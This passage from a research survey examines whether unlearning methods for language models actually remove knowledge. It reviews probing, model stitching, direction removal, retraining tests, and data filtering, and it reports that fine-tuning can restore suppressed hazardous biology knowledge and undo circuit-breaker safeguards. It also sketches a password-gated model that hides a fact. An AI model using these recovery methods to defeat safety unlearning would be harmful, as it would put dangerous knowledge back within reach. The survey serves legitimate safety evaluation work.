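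This control rules out memorised answers but not educated guesses. After enough training on questions about recent news, a decoder may learn that the answer is often a year in the 2000s. The set about invented authors has 400 questions on only 20 people, so a decoder could also learn something about an author from one question that helps with another. The study didn't train the same decoders on a model that never learned the material, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from guessing.

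Goel and colleagues offer a partial way to separate old information from new. They compare a model's activations before and after unlearning and divide what each version contains about a target Y into two parts:

I(Y; before) = found only before + shared

I(Y; after) = found only after + shared

Information present only before unlearning is what the unlearning removed, and information present both before and after is what it left behind. The method estimates this shared information by training a probe on each version of the model and forcing the two probes to make the same predictions. This excludes information found only after unlearning, which would be a trace of the unlearning itself and could mislead a simple probe. However, both versions read the same text, so some of the shared information could come from that text and not from memory. Y also still indicates only whether a text belonged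 to the forget set.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also compared models before and after unlearning. It reports that in five languages the activations stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that, with a slightly larger early change in Chinese. The paper concludes that the knowledge stays largely intact. The measurement doesn't establish this, because a single date may account for a tiny part of a layer's activations, so the activations could be almost identical even if the model had lost the date.

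### Training a model against the decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues used their decoders to build a new unlearning method, PARS. While the model trains to suppress the forgotten answers, decoders at four of its layers train to recover them, and the model's loss goes down when they fail. With L_f for the forgetting loss and L_r for the loss on retained facts, the objective is to minimise

L_f + α × L_r − β × (average loss of the best decoders)

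where α and β set the weight of each part. After this training, the model answered the O'Grady question with 2012, and the decoder at layer 28 produced no year at all.

Layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS trained against, so we would expect PARS to look best there. Sampling many replies is a more independent test. On the questions about invented authors, the researchers scored how often the right answer appeared anywhere in 64 sampled replies. The original model scored 84.3 and the PARS model 73.7, a small drop for a method that the paper credits with "perfect" forgetting on this benchmark. The measure has problems, since RMU scored 96.7, higher than the original model, which suggests that varied guessing can raise the score. Even so, the PARS result doesn't support the claim that the answers are gone.

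### Putting the original parts back

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Researchers can find out what a part of the model contributes by changing that part and observing what happens to the output.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind on Llama-2-7B and another open model, OLMo-7B. They treated part of each layer as a memory that holds many value vectors. For each token, the layer computes a coefficient for every value vector and adds them up:

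output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here the v's are fixed weights, and the coefficients m depend on the text. Another part, called attention, moves information between tokens. The researchers made each model unlearn ten well-known concepts, then restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs, five layers at a time. Their recovery score was 0 if this brought the model's predictions no closer to the original model's, and 1 if the two sets of predictions matched completely.

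Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with every score below 0.001. Restoring the attention outputs in later layers gave scores above 0.4, and restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring attention and coefficients together raised the score above 0.9. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning had changed how the models retrieve knowledge but left the knowledge in place.

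The results show that the training barely changed the value vectors in any way that mattered. But a value vector that favours "1948" could serve hundreds of facts about that year. It is part of a fact about the WHO because a question about the WHO's founding gives it a large coefficient, and the training changed the coefficients. Another difficulty is that the restored coefficients came from the original model as it worked on the same question, so they may have supplied the answer themselves.

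### Neurons that learn to suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, avoided borrowing anything from the original model during a reply. They estimated how much each neuron, meaning each single number in the activations, helps or hinders the forgotten answer. The estimate is

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the answer, and ∂P/∂h is how fast P would change if h changed slightly. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1 gets +0.2, so it supports the answer. With a slope of −0.1, it gets −0.2 and works against it.

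Training can make an answer less likely by weakening the neurons that support it or by strengthening the ones that oppose it. Only the first looks like erasure. Yang and colleagues used several methods, including DPO, NPO and RMU, to make Llama 3.2 3B unlearn facts about celebrities, and compared how strongly neurons supported or opposed the answers before and after. For most methods, opposition to the answer grew much more than support for it shrank. The researchers call the neurons that newly oppose the answer "spurious unlearning neurons".

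This is close to what we would expect if the fact were still there but blocked. But the scores are estimates based on very small changes, and neurons interact, so adding the scores up doesn't exactly account for what the model does. A neuron that supports the right country for one celebrity may also support that country for many others, so it could keep its score even if the link to that celebrity were gone.

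Yang and colleagues also turned this measure into a training method, SSIUU. It penalizes changes in the influence of the neurons that oppose the answer, so the model has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening its support. They report that support then fell in every layer while opposition grew much less. As with PARS, the training targeted the measure itself, so we need a different test to tell whether the model also lost the knowledge.

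### Stitching two models together

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (November 2026) extended the idea of restoring activations. They ran the original model and an unlearned version on the same question. At one chosen layer, they replaced all the unlearned model's activations with the original's, then used the unlearned model's remaining layers to produce the answer. They call this stitching, with the original model as the donor.

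The donor model, Zephyr-7B, answered 65.0% of 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly. Its unlearned versions scored 30.3% with RMU, 24.2% with ELM and 46.0% with SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO. Guessing would score 25%. A stitch at layer 7 of 32 raised the RMU version to 65.8% and the ELM version to 62.5%, and a stitch at layer 14 raised the SimNPO version to 65.4%.

These figures may not show that the knowledge survived, because the donor never lost it and its activations may have supplied the answers. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by giving the donor the same questions with the options in a different order. The stitched models chose the correct letter for the donor's version at least 60% of the time, and the correct letter for their own version about 12% of the time. They conclude that the donor's activations supplied the answers.

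The test is less decisive than that. A full stitch replaces the activations of every token, so the later layers can't access the unlearned model's own version of the question. They would follow the donor's order even if the donor's activations contained only the question and the later layers produced the answer. Another result suggests this may have happened. When the researchers replaced only the last token's activations, which the model uses to produce its letter, RMU and ELM stayed at their unlearned scores. The donor apparently hadn't computed a letter by that layer. But it may already have added useful knowledge to the other tokens' activations, so stitching alone can't show where the answer came from.

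RMU changed only three of the model's 32 layers (6, 7 and 8). Restoring the original layer 6 raised accuracy to 63%, and restoring layer 7 instead raised it to 62%. If one of those layers had held the missing facts, restoring the other shouldn't have brought them back. It seems more likely that the three altered layers together disrupt how the model processes the question, and that the facts are stored elsewhere or in several places.

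The best evidence in the paper doesn't use a donor. For each unlearned model, Sharma and Trivedi subtracted its average activations on general-knowledge questions from its average activations on the WMDP biology questions. They then removed the resulting direction from the activations at a single layer while the model answered 891 held-out questions. They also trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations. One predicted the letter of the right answer, and the other judged each option separately.

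| Model | Its own answers | Probe for the right letter | Probe judging each option | Answers after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 67% | 63% | – |
| RMU | 30.3% | 33% | 48% | 48.9% |
| ELM | 24.2% | 32% | 51% | 39.4% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 53% | 59% | – |

Removing the direction recovered about half of what RMU had lost and over a third of what ELM had lost, without lowering accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Random changes of the same size didn't produce a similar recovery. A single direction, the same for all 891 questions, can't contain their answers, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights. By the definition of deletion, these methods had not deleted the knowledge. This result is new for RMU, since the rewordings that Jang and colleagues tried had recovered almost nothing from it.

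The probe that scored each option also supports this result, but it is weaker evidence because a probe might also learn surface features of right answers, such as their length. The letter probe's accuracy for RMU was 33%, not far above guessing, so a tester who used only that probe might have concluded that almost all the knowledge was gone.

None of the three unlearned models had learned to refuse or to give a particular false answer, so we can't assume these figures hold for refusal training or SDF. But researchers could apply the same method to those cases. For example, they could take the model that learned the false fact that cakes should be baked at 450°F, remove a direction that separates implanted subjects from ordinary ones, and ask for the temperature again with 450°F excluded from the possible answers.

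## Retraining on some facts to see whether others come back

A researcher has to know where to look to remove a direction from a model's activations. Fine-tuning doesn't require this, because it adjusts whichever weights improve the answers. But fine-tuning can also add new facts to the model. If someone trains a model on "The WHO was founded in 1948" and it then answers 1948, we can't tell whether the date was already stored in its weights.

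Deeb and Roger's retraining test gets around this by training on some of the removed facts and asking about others:

1. Testers collect facts that the model knows, making sure that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. They divide the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
3. They make the model unlearn both sets.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers to T.
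5. They ask it about V.

If the unlearning only taught the model a habit, such as avoiding any true founding year, retraining on T should break that habit for V as well. If the facts in V are really gone, retraining on T can't supply them.

Earlier researchers often measured how quickly a model relearned the forgotten material itself. That speed is hard to interpret because nobody knows how quickly a model that retained none of the material would learn it. If the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, testers can train on T for as long as they like without teaching the model V.

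The facts in T therefore need to be independent of those in V. If T included the year of the WHO's fiftieth anniversary, the model could infer the founding year in V. Some leaks are easier to miss. For example, WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, had two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates like these, along with questions that test a skill, and kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

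They write the developer's goal as finding the unlearning method U that achieves

min over U of max over A of E[ accuracy on V of A(U(θ), T) ]

where θ is the original weights, A is an attack that can use the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and E is the average over random splits. The attacker gets to choose the best attack, so one that works is enough. Deeb and Roger tried only fine-tuning on T, and another attack might recover more.

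### Measuring how much comes back

The result of the test is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with a question format can help even a model that has forgotten nothing.

The formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. In an invented example, after retraining, the original model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 70.4%. The recovery rate is 88%, but it falls to 82.5% if we count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31%, so a rate near 30% can mean that nothing came back.

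### What came back from Llama 3

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts and ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024. The results here come from the February 2025 version of their paper, which corrects an earlier one.

| Dataset | Example | When the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Pac-Man came out in 1980 | Pretraining |
| MMLU, an exam-style benchmark | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have a high resistance | Pretraining |
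| WMDP, without near-duplicates | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a program can make | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning, just before the experiment |

Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits (628 facts) served as T and one as V. For MMLU, each split was a whole group of subjects, and the groups had little in common. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and the final test used four-option questions, so a method had to affect a fact in more than one format to do well.

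Deeb and Roger tested three methods. Gradient difference suppresses the true text while training on a retain set. RMU, introduced in the section on rewording, scrambles the activations on the forgotten material. Random Incorrect Answer, a form of counterfactual tuning, trains the model on a sentence for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question. If the question is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, the training sentences give the year as 1971, 1973 and 1978. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained facts fell by no more than 5%.

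Before retraining, gradient difference and RMU had considerably lowered accuracy on the facts they were meant to remove, while Random Incorrect Answer had lowered it less. After retraining on T, the recovery rate on the facts from pretraining was at least 88% for all three methods, so the models had retained most of what they had supposedly unlearned. The limited number of questions makes each accuracy uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points, which is far too little to change this conclusion.

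Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they also had to protect other knowledge. They applied RMU to the Years facts with increasing strength, until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, but most of the forgotten years still came back after retraining. They also tried restricting the loss to the year in each sentence, since the other words carry no information about the answer. This did not significantly change the results for gradient difference or Random Incorrect Answer.

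### A model built to hide birthdays

A test for surviving facts needs to be checked on facts that have certainly survived, so Deeb and Roger built a model that contained some. They froze the second half of its layers and trained the first half on random birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference to train the second half to stop giving some of the answers. The birthdays must still have been in the model, because the layers that had learned them didn't change.

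The retain set consisted of other people's random birthdays, so the model had to stop giving some people's birthdays while still giving others'. After this training, it got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back up to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays that nobody had tried to remove.

Getting a model to hide birthdays this way took an extensive search for settings and several attempts, while recovering them did not need repeated attempts. But confining the blockage to known layers is artificial, and ordinary training may hide facts in ways that are harder to undo.

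### The repeated names

In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered the random birthdays too. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names. The random generator had produced a few names more than once, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and ran the experiment again. This time the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer, but stayed high for RMU.

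A rate below 35% is close to what guessing would produce. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, its best score on V was 31.2%. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the best of several training settings would raise a guesser's score somewhat. As far as this test can show, then, two of the three methods removed the birthdays. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names had made them recoverable before.

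The hidden-birthday model makes this negative result more convincing, because it shows that the test can recover random birthdays when they are there.

The birthdays also help to settle a doubt about Random Incorrect Answer. While retraining on T, a model could learn to pick whichever option it had never been trained to state, which is always the right one. That rule would give the right answers to V even if the original memory had gone. The information would still be in the weights, but only because of how the developer chose the false answers. However, the method never trained the model to state the true birthdays either, and the model did not learn to use this rule during retraining, so the pretrained facts more likely came back because the original memory had survived.

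Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts and then ask it to forget them will make unlearning look better than it is. Many benchmarks work this way, including Reisizadeh and colleagues' questions about invented authors and Chen and colleagues' profiles of invented people, both described earlier. Researchers like invented facts because they know exactly which texts about them the model was trained on. Failing to remove such facts still counts against a method, but a method that succeeds may fail on a fact like the WHO's founding year, which appeared in thousands of training documents.

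The warning itself rests on one dataset, and the RMU result shows that even a fact from fine-tuning can survive.

### Facts that return with the wording of the question

Invented facts can also come back when the retraining data contain none of the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on all the authors and made it forget ten of them with suppression methods, including NPO and gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training loss. Then they tested whether the model could still give an author's full name from a place and date of birth.

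They compared two kinds of retraining data. One asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the names of different authors, but in the same words as the test: "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei, Taiwan…?" To measure how alike two texts were, they used

similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

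The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and those about the same authors only 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on text with the same wording brought the names back within a few updates, but retraining on text about the same authors brought back none. The researchers counted a success only when the exact full name appeared. Nobody could guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from questions about a writer from Taipei, so the name must have come from the weights.

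They explain this by splitting each answer into a stock phrase ("The full name of the author is…") and the name itself. During unlearning, average loss rose more on the stock phrase than on the name. Suppression had mainly taught the model not to start the sentence, so once it could start the sentence again, it also produced the name.

This could explain how facts come back in Deeb and Roger's test, where T and V share the same four-option format, but it doesn't weaken their conclusion about pretrained facts. A question's layout contains no information about when Pac-Man came out, so if a familiar layout is enough to bring the year back, the year was still in the weights.

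A failure to recover a fact through retraining can be hard to interpret. The questions about the same authors included their names, as in "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." The model was trained on text that contained the answer but still didn't give it when asked. A tester who tried only this kind of retraining might have concluded that the names were gone.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier claim that training on text about a related topic is best at restoring forgotten material. The earlier comparison had given the related text more training steps. With equal steps, most of its advantage disappeared, and for Harry Potter even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages about the character. But the score measured overlap with the original model's wording, so part of the improvement may come from a damaged model learning to write normally again.

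Their remedy is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. Unlearning then suppresses the name and the words around it about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded set, retraining on the original wording brought back none of the names. The model also kept more of what it was meant to keep, with overlap on retained answers rising from 0.10 to 0.41. The facts may really have been removed, but the model had learned them in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also used several wordings of each fact for unlearning, and the pretrained facts still came back. Those wordings may have been too similar to make a difference.

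In the same paper, Yoon and colleagues found that retraining on similar wording reversed refusal training far more easily than it reversed the suppression methods. Their explanation is that refusal training only covers the answer with a refusal and doesn't remove the knowledge.

### Models that resist retraining

The retraining test assumes that fine-tuning works normally on the unlearned model. Some developers try to prevent that, so that nobody can train a released model to do harm. One method, RepNoise, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. If the noise only blocked retraining, the model would seem to have lost knowledge it still had.

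Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. They tried many learning rates and training lengths, and some of these settings raised accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model did. Another defence, Tampering Attack Resistance, fails against fine-tuning with low-rank updates. Yoon and colleagues also found that low-rank retraining brought back the author names in their experiment faster than full retraining did. A failure to recover facts is therefore weak evidence that they were deleted, unless the testers varied the training.

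A better defence against retraining would be harder to detect. Suppose a developer trained a model to give the WHO's founding year only when the prompt contained a long password, and made the model resist every known kind of fine-tuning. Retraining the model on other facts would not bring the year back, but anyone with the password could still get it.

Deeb and Roger mention another weakness, which applies even to a model that can be retrained. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, undoing it for T may leave the facts in V hidden.

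### Edits that wear off

Knowledge editing might hide facts in this way, since ROME calculates a separate change for each one. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) studied what happens to such edits when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. They edited 50 facts with ROME and other methods, then trained the edited models on unrelated material such as web pages and film reviews.

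The edits were less durable than ordinary knowledge. About 80% of a comparison set of unedited facts survived both the editing and the fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang suggest that facts learned in pretraining are more durable than an edit to one layer because pretraining texts word them in many ways.

When an edit wore off, the original answer seldom returned. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. Before the edit, the model gave Microsoft a probability of 26% and Nokia 20%. Afterwards it gave Apple 99%. After two rounds of training on web pages, its top three answers were Intel at 25%, Nokia at 15% and Google at 8%, with Microsoft no longer among them. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the earlier knowledge.

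That may be too generous to ROME. Wen and Zhang removed every passage containing the true answer from the training text to keep the text from influencing the result. A model trained on thousands of web pages that never contain the word "Microsoft" may become less likely to write it, whatever it knows about Windows Mobile. The model could also have kept the original answer without ranking it first, and Wen and Zhang didn't compare that answer's probability with its probability in a model that never knew the fact.

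Their experiment also differs from a retraining test, because none of the training text corrected other edited facts. In the closest case, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 other true facts, written in the same form as the edits. ROME's edits survived this better than those of the other methods. But the model hadn't known these 3,000 facts before, so learning them didn't involve undoing an edit.

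### Restoring facts after training on false documents

Another approach is to train a model on false documents, then train it to forget those documents and see what it says instead. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They changed some of the facts, for example saying that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages based on the false versions. Each false fact appeared about 60 times.

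Llama 3 8B initially got 65.8% of the original facts right. Training it on passages that contained only false facts lowered this only slightly, to 61.5%. When each passage also included four correct facts about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell to 45.7%. The researchers think the extra facts had this effect because they made the passages longer and more varied.

They then applied three unlearning methods to the false passages. Gradient ascent and NPO make those passages less probable. The third, which they call KL, pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from what they were. None of the methods used the correct facts. The table covers the facts that the original model got right and the model trained on the false passages got wrong.

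| Method | Original answer came back | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

With NPO, overall accuracy rose to 63.4%, nearly its original level. Counterfactual tuning had changed the answers, but most of the original facts were evidently still in the weights. The retain set can't explain much of the recovery, even though it was ordinary web text that might have mentioned some of these people, because the other two methods used the same set.

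Some of the restored answers may be good guesses. Once a model stops giving a false nationality, it could infer a likely one from the person's name. Citizenship and languages came back often, while causes of death and awards mostly didn't. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to how well the original model knew each kind of fact, but the same pattern would appear if some kinds were easier to guess than others. Testing a model that had never learned about these people would help to separate the two explanations.

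The false training may also have been easier to undo than usual. Both rounds used low-rank updates to the same parts of the model, so the second could cancel much of the first. The false training also mentioned each fact only 60 times, while Slocum and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents for each of theirs. Accuracy also fell on the same kinds of facts about people the false passages never mentioned. The model seems to have partly learned a general tendency to get such questions wrong, which should be easier to reverse than many separate false facts.

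How much came back also depended on the text used for unlearning. When the researchers gave KL only the false facts, without the unrelated material, the model's final accuracy was 57.7% instead of 42.0%. Both runs started from the same weights, so the 42.0% result had greatly understated what those weights contained.

None of the three methods recovered much accuracy after one kind of false training. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five of the famous people, so that statements about someone named John, for example, became statements about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. The contradictory statements may have destroyed the original facts, or the facts may still have been in the model but not recoverable by these methods. Retraining the model on the correct answers to some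 of the questions might have shown which was true, but nobody ran that test.

### Telling implanted facts from true ones

We know much less about reversing SDF. In a small 2026 student project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino implants a belief with SDF and then trains the model out of it, tracking its answers to 34 questions. Such experiments are evidence about deletion only if the second round of training doesn't supply the true fact.

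Roger proposed a stricter test in April 2025, in a comment on Wang and colleagues' post about SDF. Researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, use 50 of them to train it to tell true facts from false ones, and then see whether it could recognise the other 50. Roger doubted that ordinary questioning would reveal what a capable model believes if the model detects that it is being tested. Fine-tuning on examples of the task should make it perform the task as well as it can. Roger expected the models in the post to fail the test by learning to pick out the implanted falsehoods, and expected the same of the models that had learned false facts in the unlearning experiments.

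No published study seems to have run the test in this form. The closest is the leave-one-out probe from Slocum and colleagues, which picked out most implanted falsehoods but missed those about recent events. Their probe could use only a weighted sum of one layer's activations, whereas fine-tuning can change how the whole model processes a statement, so Roger's test might detect the falsehoods that the probe missed.

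The test would have to include some facts on which the model's preferred answer is correct. Suppose instead that every example concerned an implanted falsehood and asked a question such as "350°F or 450°F?" The model prefers the false option each time, so the first 50 examples could teach it to choose whichever option it finds less plausible. It would then get the other 50 right without any memory of the truth. Some of the true facts should also come from synthetic documents, or the model could learn to recognise the documents instead of the falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* takes a similar precaution in training, by sometimes putting true facts in the marked field so that the field doesn't become a sign of falsehood.

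A test with fifty facts would also detect only a fairly strong ability to tell the two apart. Guessing would give 25 right answers on average, and 33 or more about once in 60 tries. A model that could recognise 60% of the falsehoods would average 30, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

If a model got well above half right, it might be detecting the surprised tone of the synthetic documents rather than recalling the facts they replaced. If it did no better than guessing, the original fact could still be in the weights as one of two candidates.

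## Comparison with models that never learned the fact

Many of the tests described so far compare an unlearned model's performance with chance, which is often the wrong baseline. A model that had never read about the WHO's founding might still know that governments set up many international bodies just after the Second World War, so it would guess 1948 more often than 1938. Training it on the founding years of other United Nations agencies would improve its guesses further. To distinguish such guesses from memory, researchers need a second model that resembles the first but never learned the fact. They can make one by filtering out the relevant text before pretraining, but this is expensive, and any filter will miss some of the text.

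Probe results also need this comparison. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text after filtering out medical content. Their largest filtered models scored about chance on two medical exams, but a linear probe distinguished medical words from other words in the filtered models' activations almost as well as in an ordinary model's. The probe did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so Rathi and Radford suspect that it was separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Goel and colleagues' probe, which identified the forget-set texts after unlearning, might therefore have had some success even with a model that had never read those texts.

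### How fast an ignorant model learns

Comparison with a model that never learned a subject also makes it easier to interpret how fast an unlearned model relearns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models (254 million parameters) on Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles, and used RMU to make an ordinary model unlearn biology. They then fine-tuned each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles needed 92 million.

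Shilov and colleagues also trained a model in which biology articles could change only a small, reserved set of weights. After training, they set those weights to zero. This model needed 92 million tokens as well, so it looked much more like a model that had never learned biology than the RMU model did. But the method has to be used from the start of training, so it can't remove knowledge from a finished model.

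Relearning speed can differ even between models that behave almost identically. One experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used a small model trained on English and Korean, and another trained only on English. After the bilingual model had learned to match the English-only model's outputs, even on Korean text, it still learned Korean much faster than the English-only model did in fine-tuning. A randomly initialized model that had learned to match the same outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model.

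### Filtering out hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with much larger models. The models, released in August 2025, each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Only some of them were trained on text about hazardous biology.

They had a language model list 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", from papers on the subject. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the first stage of training, which covered 500 billion tokens, and 9% in the last stage, which covered 50 billion and included more scientific papers and practice questions. The weak filter worked the same way in the first stage, but in the last stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let about half of them through. Even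 a version that used the classifier in both stages added less than 1% to the computation required.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, many of which are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models got at least half of the questions right when they were given only the options. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three got right this way, leaving 868. They also used a harder format, which presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats.

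| Training text | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Filtering reduced the models' general knowledge little, if at all. The researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra practice with multiple-choice questions, to check that the filtered models weren't simply unfamiliar with the format. Both gained only about two percentage points.

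With the options shown, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of that may come from clues left in the options, from general biology knowledge, or from documents the filters missed. On the full set of 1,273 questions, including the easily guessed ones, the filtered models scored 40% and 41%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model.

Zephyr-7B scored 30% on these questions after RMU and 24% after ELM, lower than models trained on very little material about the subject. Unlearning had probably also damaged its ability to guess well. When Sharma and Trivedi removed one direction from the ELM model's activations, its score rose to 39%, which may only mean that it could guess properly again. The RMU model's rise to 49% is harder to explain this way. But Zephyr is a different model from those in the comparison and may guess better, so only a Zephyr that had never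 learned the material could settle the question.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that changes the model's activations on dangerous text so they no longer resemble the original ones. At first, circuit breaking looked slightly better on multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The same training didn't change the scores of the filtered models, which lacked the hazardous knowledge, so the circuit-breaking models had most likely kept theirs.

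Next, they fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers about the hazardous subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, training can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the team says it counted filtered models as resistant if they stayed below the unfiltered model, and that it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

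Giving the models the answer also distinguished missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. The filtered models could answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but the filtered models that had also been through circuit breaking mostly could not. A model that only lacks a fact should be able to find it in the passage, so this failure suggests that something is blocking the subject.

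### False documents on top of ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues expected that false information would make the filtered models even harder to retrain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous-biology papers in two ways. For the "weak" version, it replaced numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes and proteins with wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. The researchers also told it to make up words occasionally and to leave common knowledge alone. For the "strong" version, it changed the papers radically and filled them with references to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed each version into the last stage of training for a strongly filtered model.

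The false documents added almost nothing. On multiple-choice tests, they seemed to slightly slow the models' learning of the real material during fine-tuning. They didn't help on the other tests, and they raised scores on hazardous biology more often than they lowered them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers raised the models' scores by familiarising them with biology in general, which made them better at exploiting clues in the questions. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting. A higher score after training on false text doesn't necessarily mean that old knowledge has come back, because these models had very little to recover.

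The researchers also doubt that the documents taught the models a coherent set of false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each paper separately. SDF bases all its documents on one description of a false world, so this experiment is weak evidence against SDF.

It also doesn't test whether false facts delete true ones, because the filters had removed most of the true material and left little for the false documents to replace. Researchers could test this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same coherent false documents, then giving both Deeb and Roger's retraining test with the true versions of the facts. If the unfiltered model did better, some of its original knowledge must have survived. If it did no better, that would be good evidence that the false documents had removed that knowledge. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although O'Brien and colleagues have released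 the necessary models.

In a smaller experiment, they did train two models whose original training data hadn't been filtered for biology to give cooperative but incompetent answers to harmful requests. Both models came from another group and had 1.7 billion parameters, and one had been trained on entirely unfiltered data. The training largely failed to protect them against attacks. But the score combined willingness to help with the quality of the help, so it doesn't show what happened to the models' knowledge of particular facts.

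### Facts invented from scratch

Behemoth, the January 2026 study described in the section on rewording, trains models only on invented facts. The main set-up has 120,000 subjects with six relations each, and each relation has one of 400 values chosen at random. A model that had never learned a particular fact would get it right about once in 400 tries, so the baseline is known without training a second model. The models also learn the facts during their original training, which avoids the worry Deeb and Roger had about their random birthdays, that facts learned in fine-tuning are unusually easy to remove.

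Iofinova and Alistarh retrained this model to give the same value for relation 1 whatever the subject. They trained on only 5% of the subjects, but the model then gave that value for nearly all of them. Its accuracy on the other facts fell from 95% to between 70% and 80%. This surprised them, because the model could have kept all its knowledge and just learned one fixed answer for relation 1. The drop shows that the training changed much more than that answer. It doesn't show that the old values were gone, because nothing else in this set-up would reveal them if they remained.

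Another set-up uses facts related like "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Training the model to give a different employer for Mary had almost no effect on which town it said she lives in. With 400 possible employers spread over 40 towns, knowing the town narrows the employer down to about ten. Identifying the employer takes log₂(400) ≈ 8.6 bits, and the town still provides log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 of those bits.

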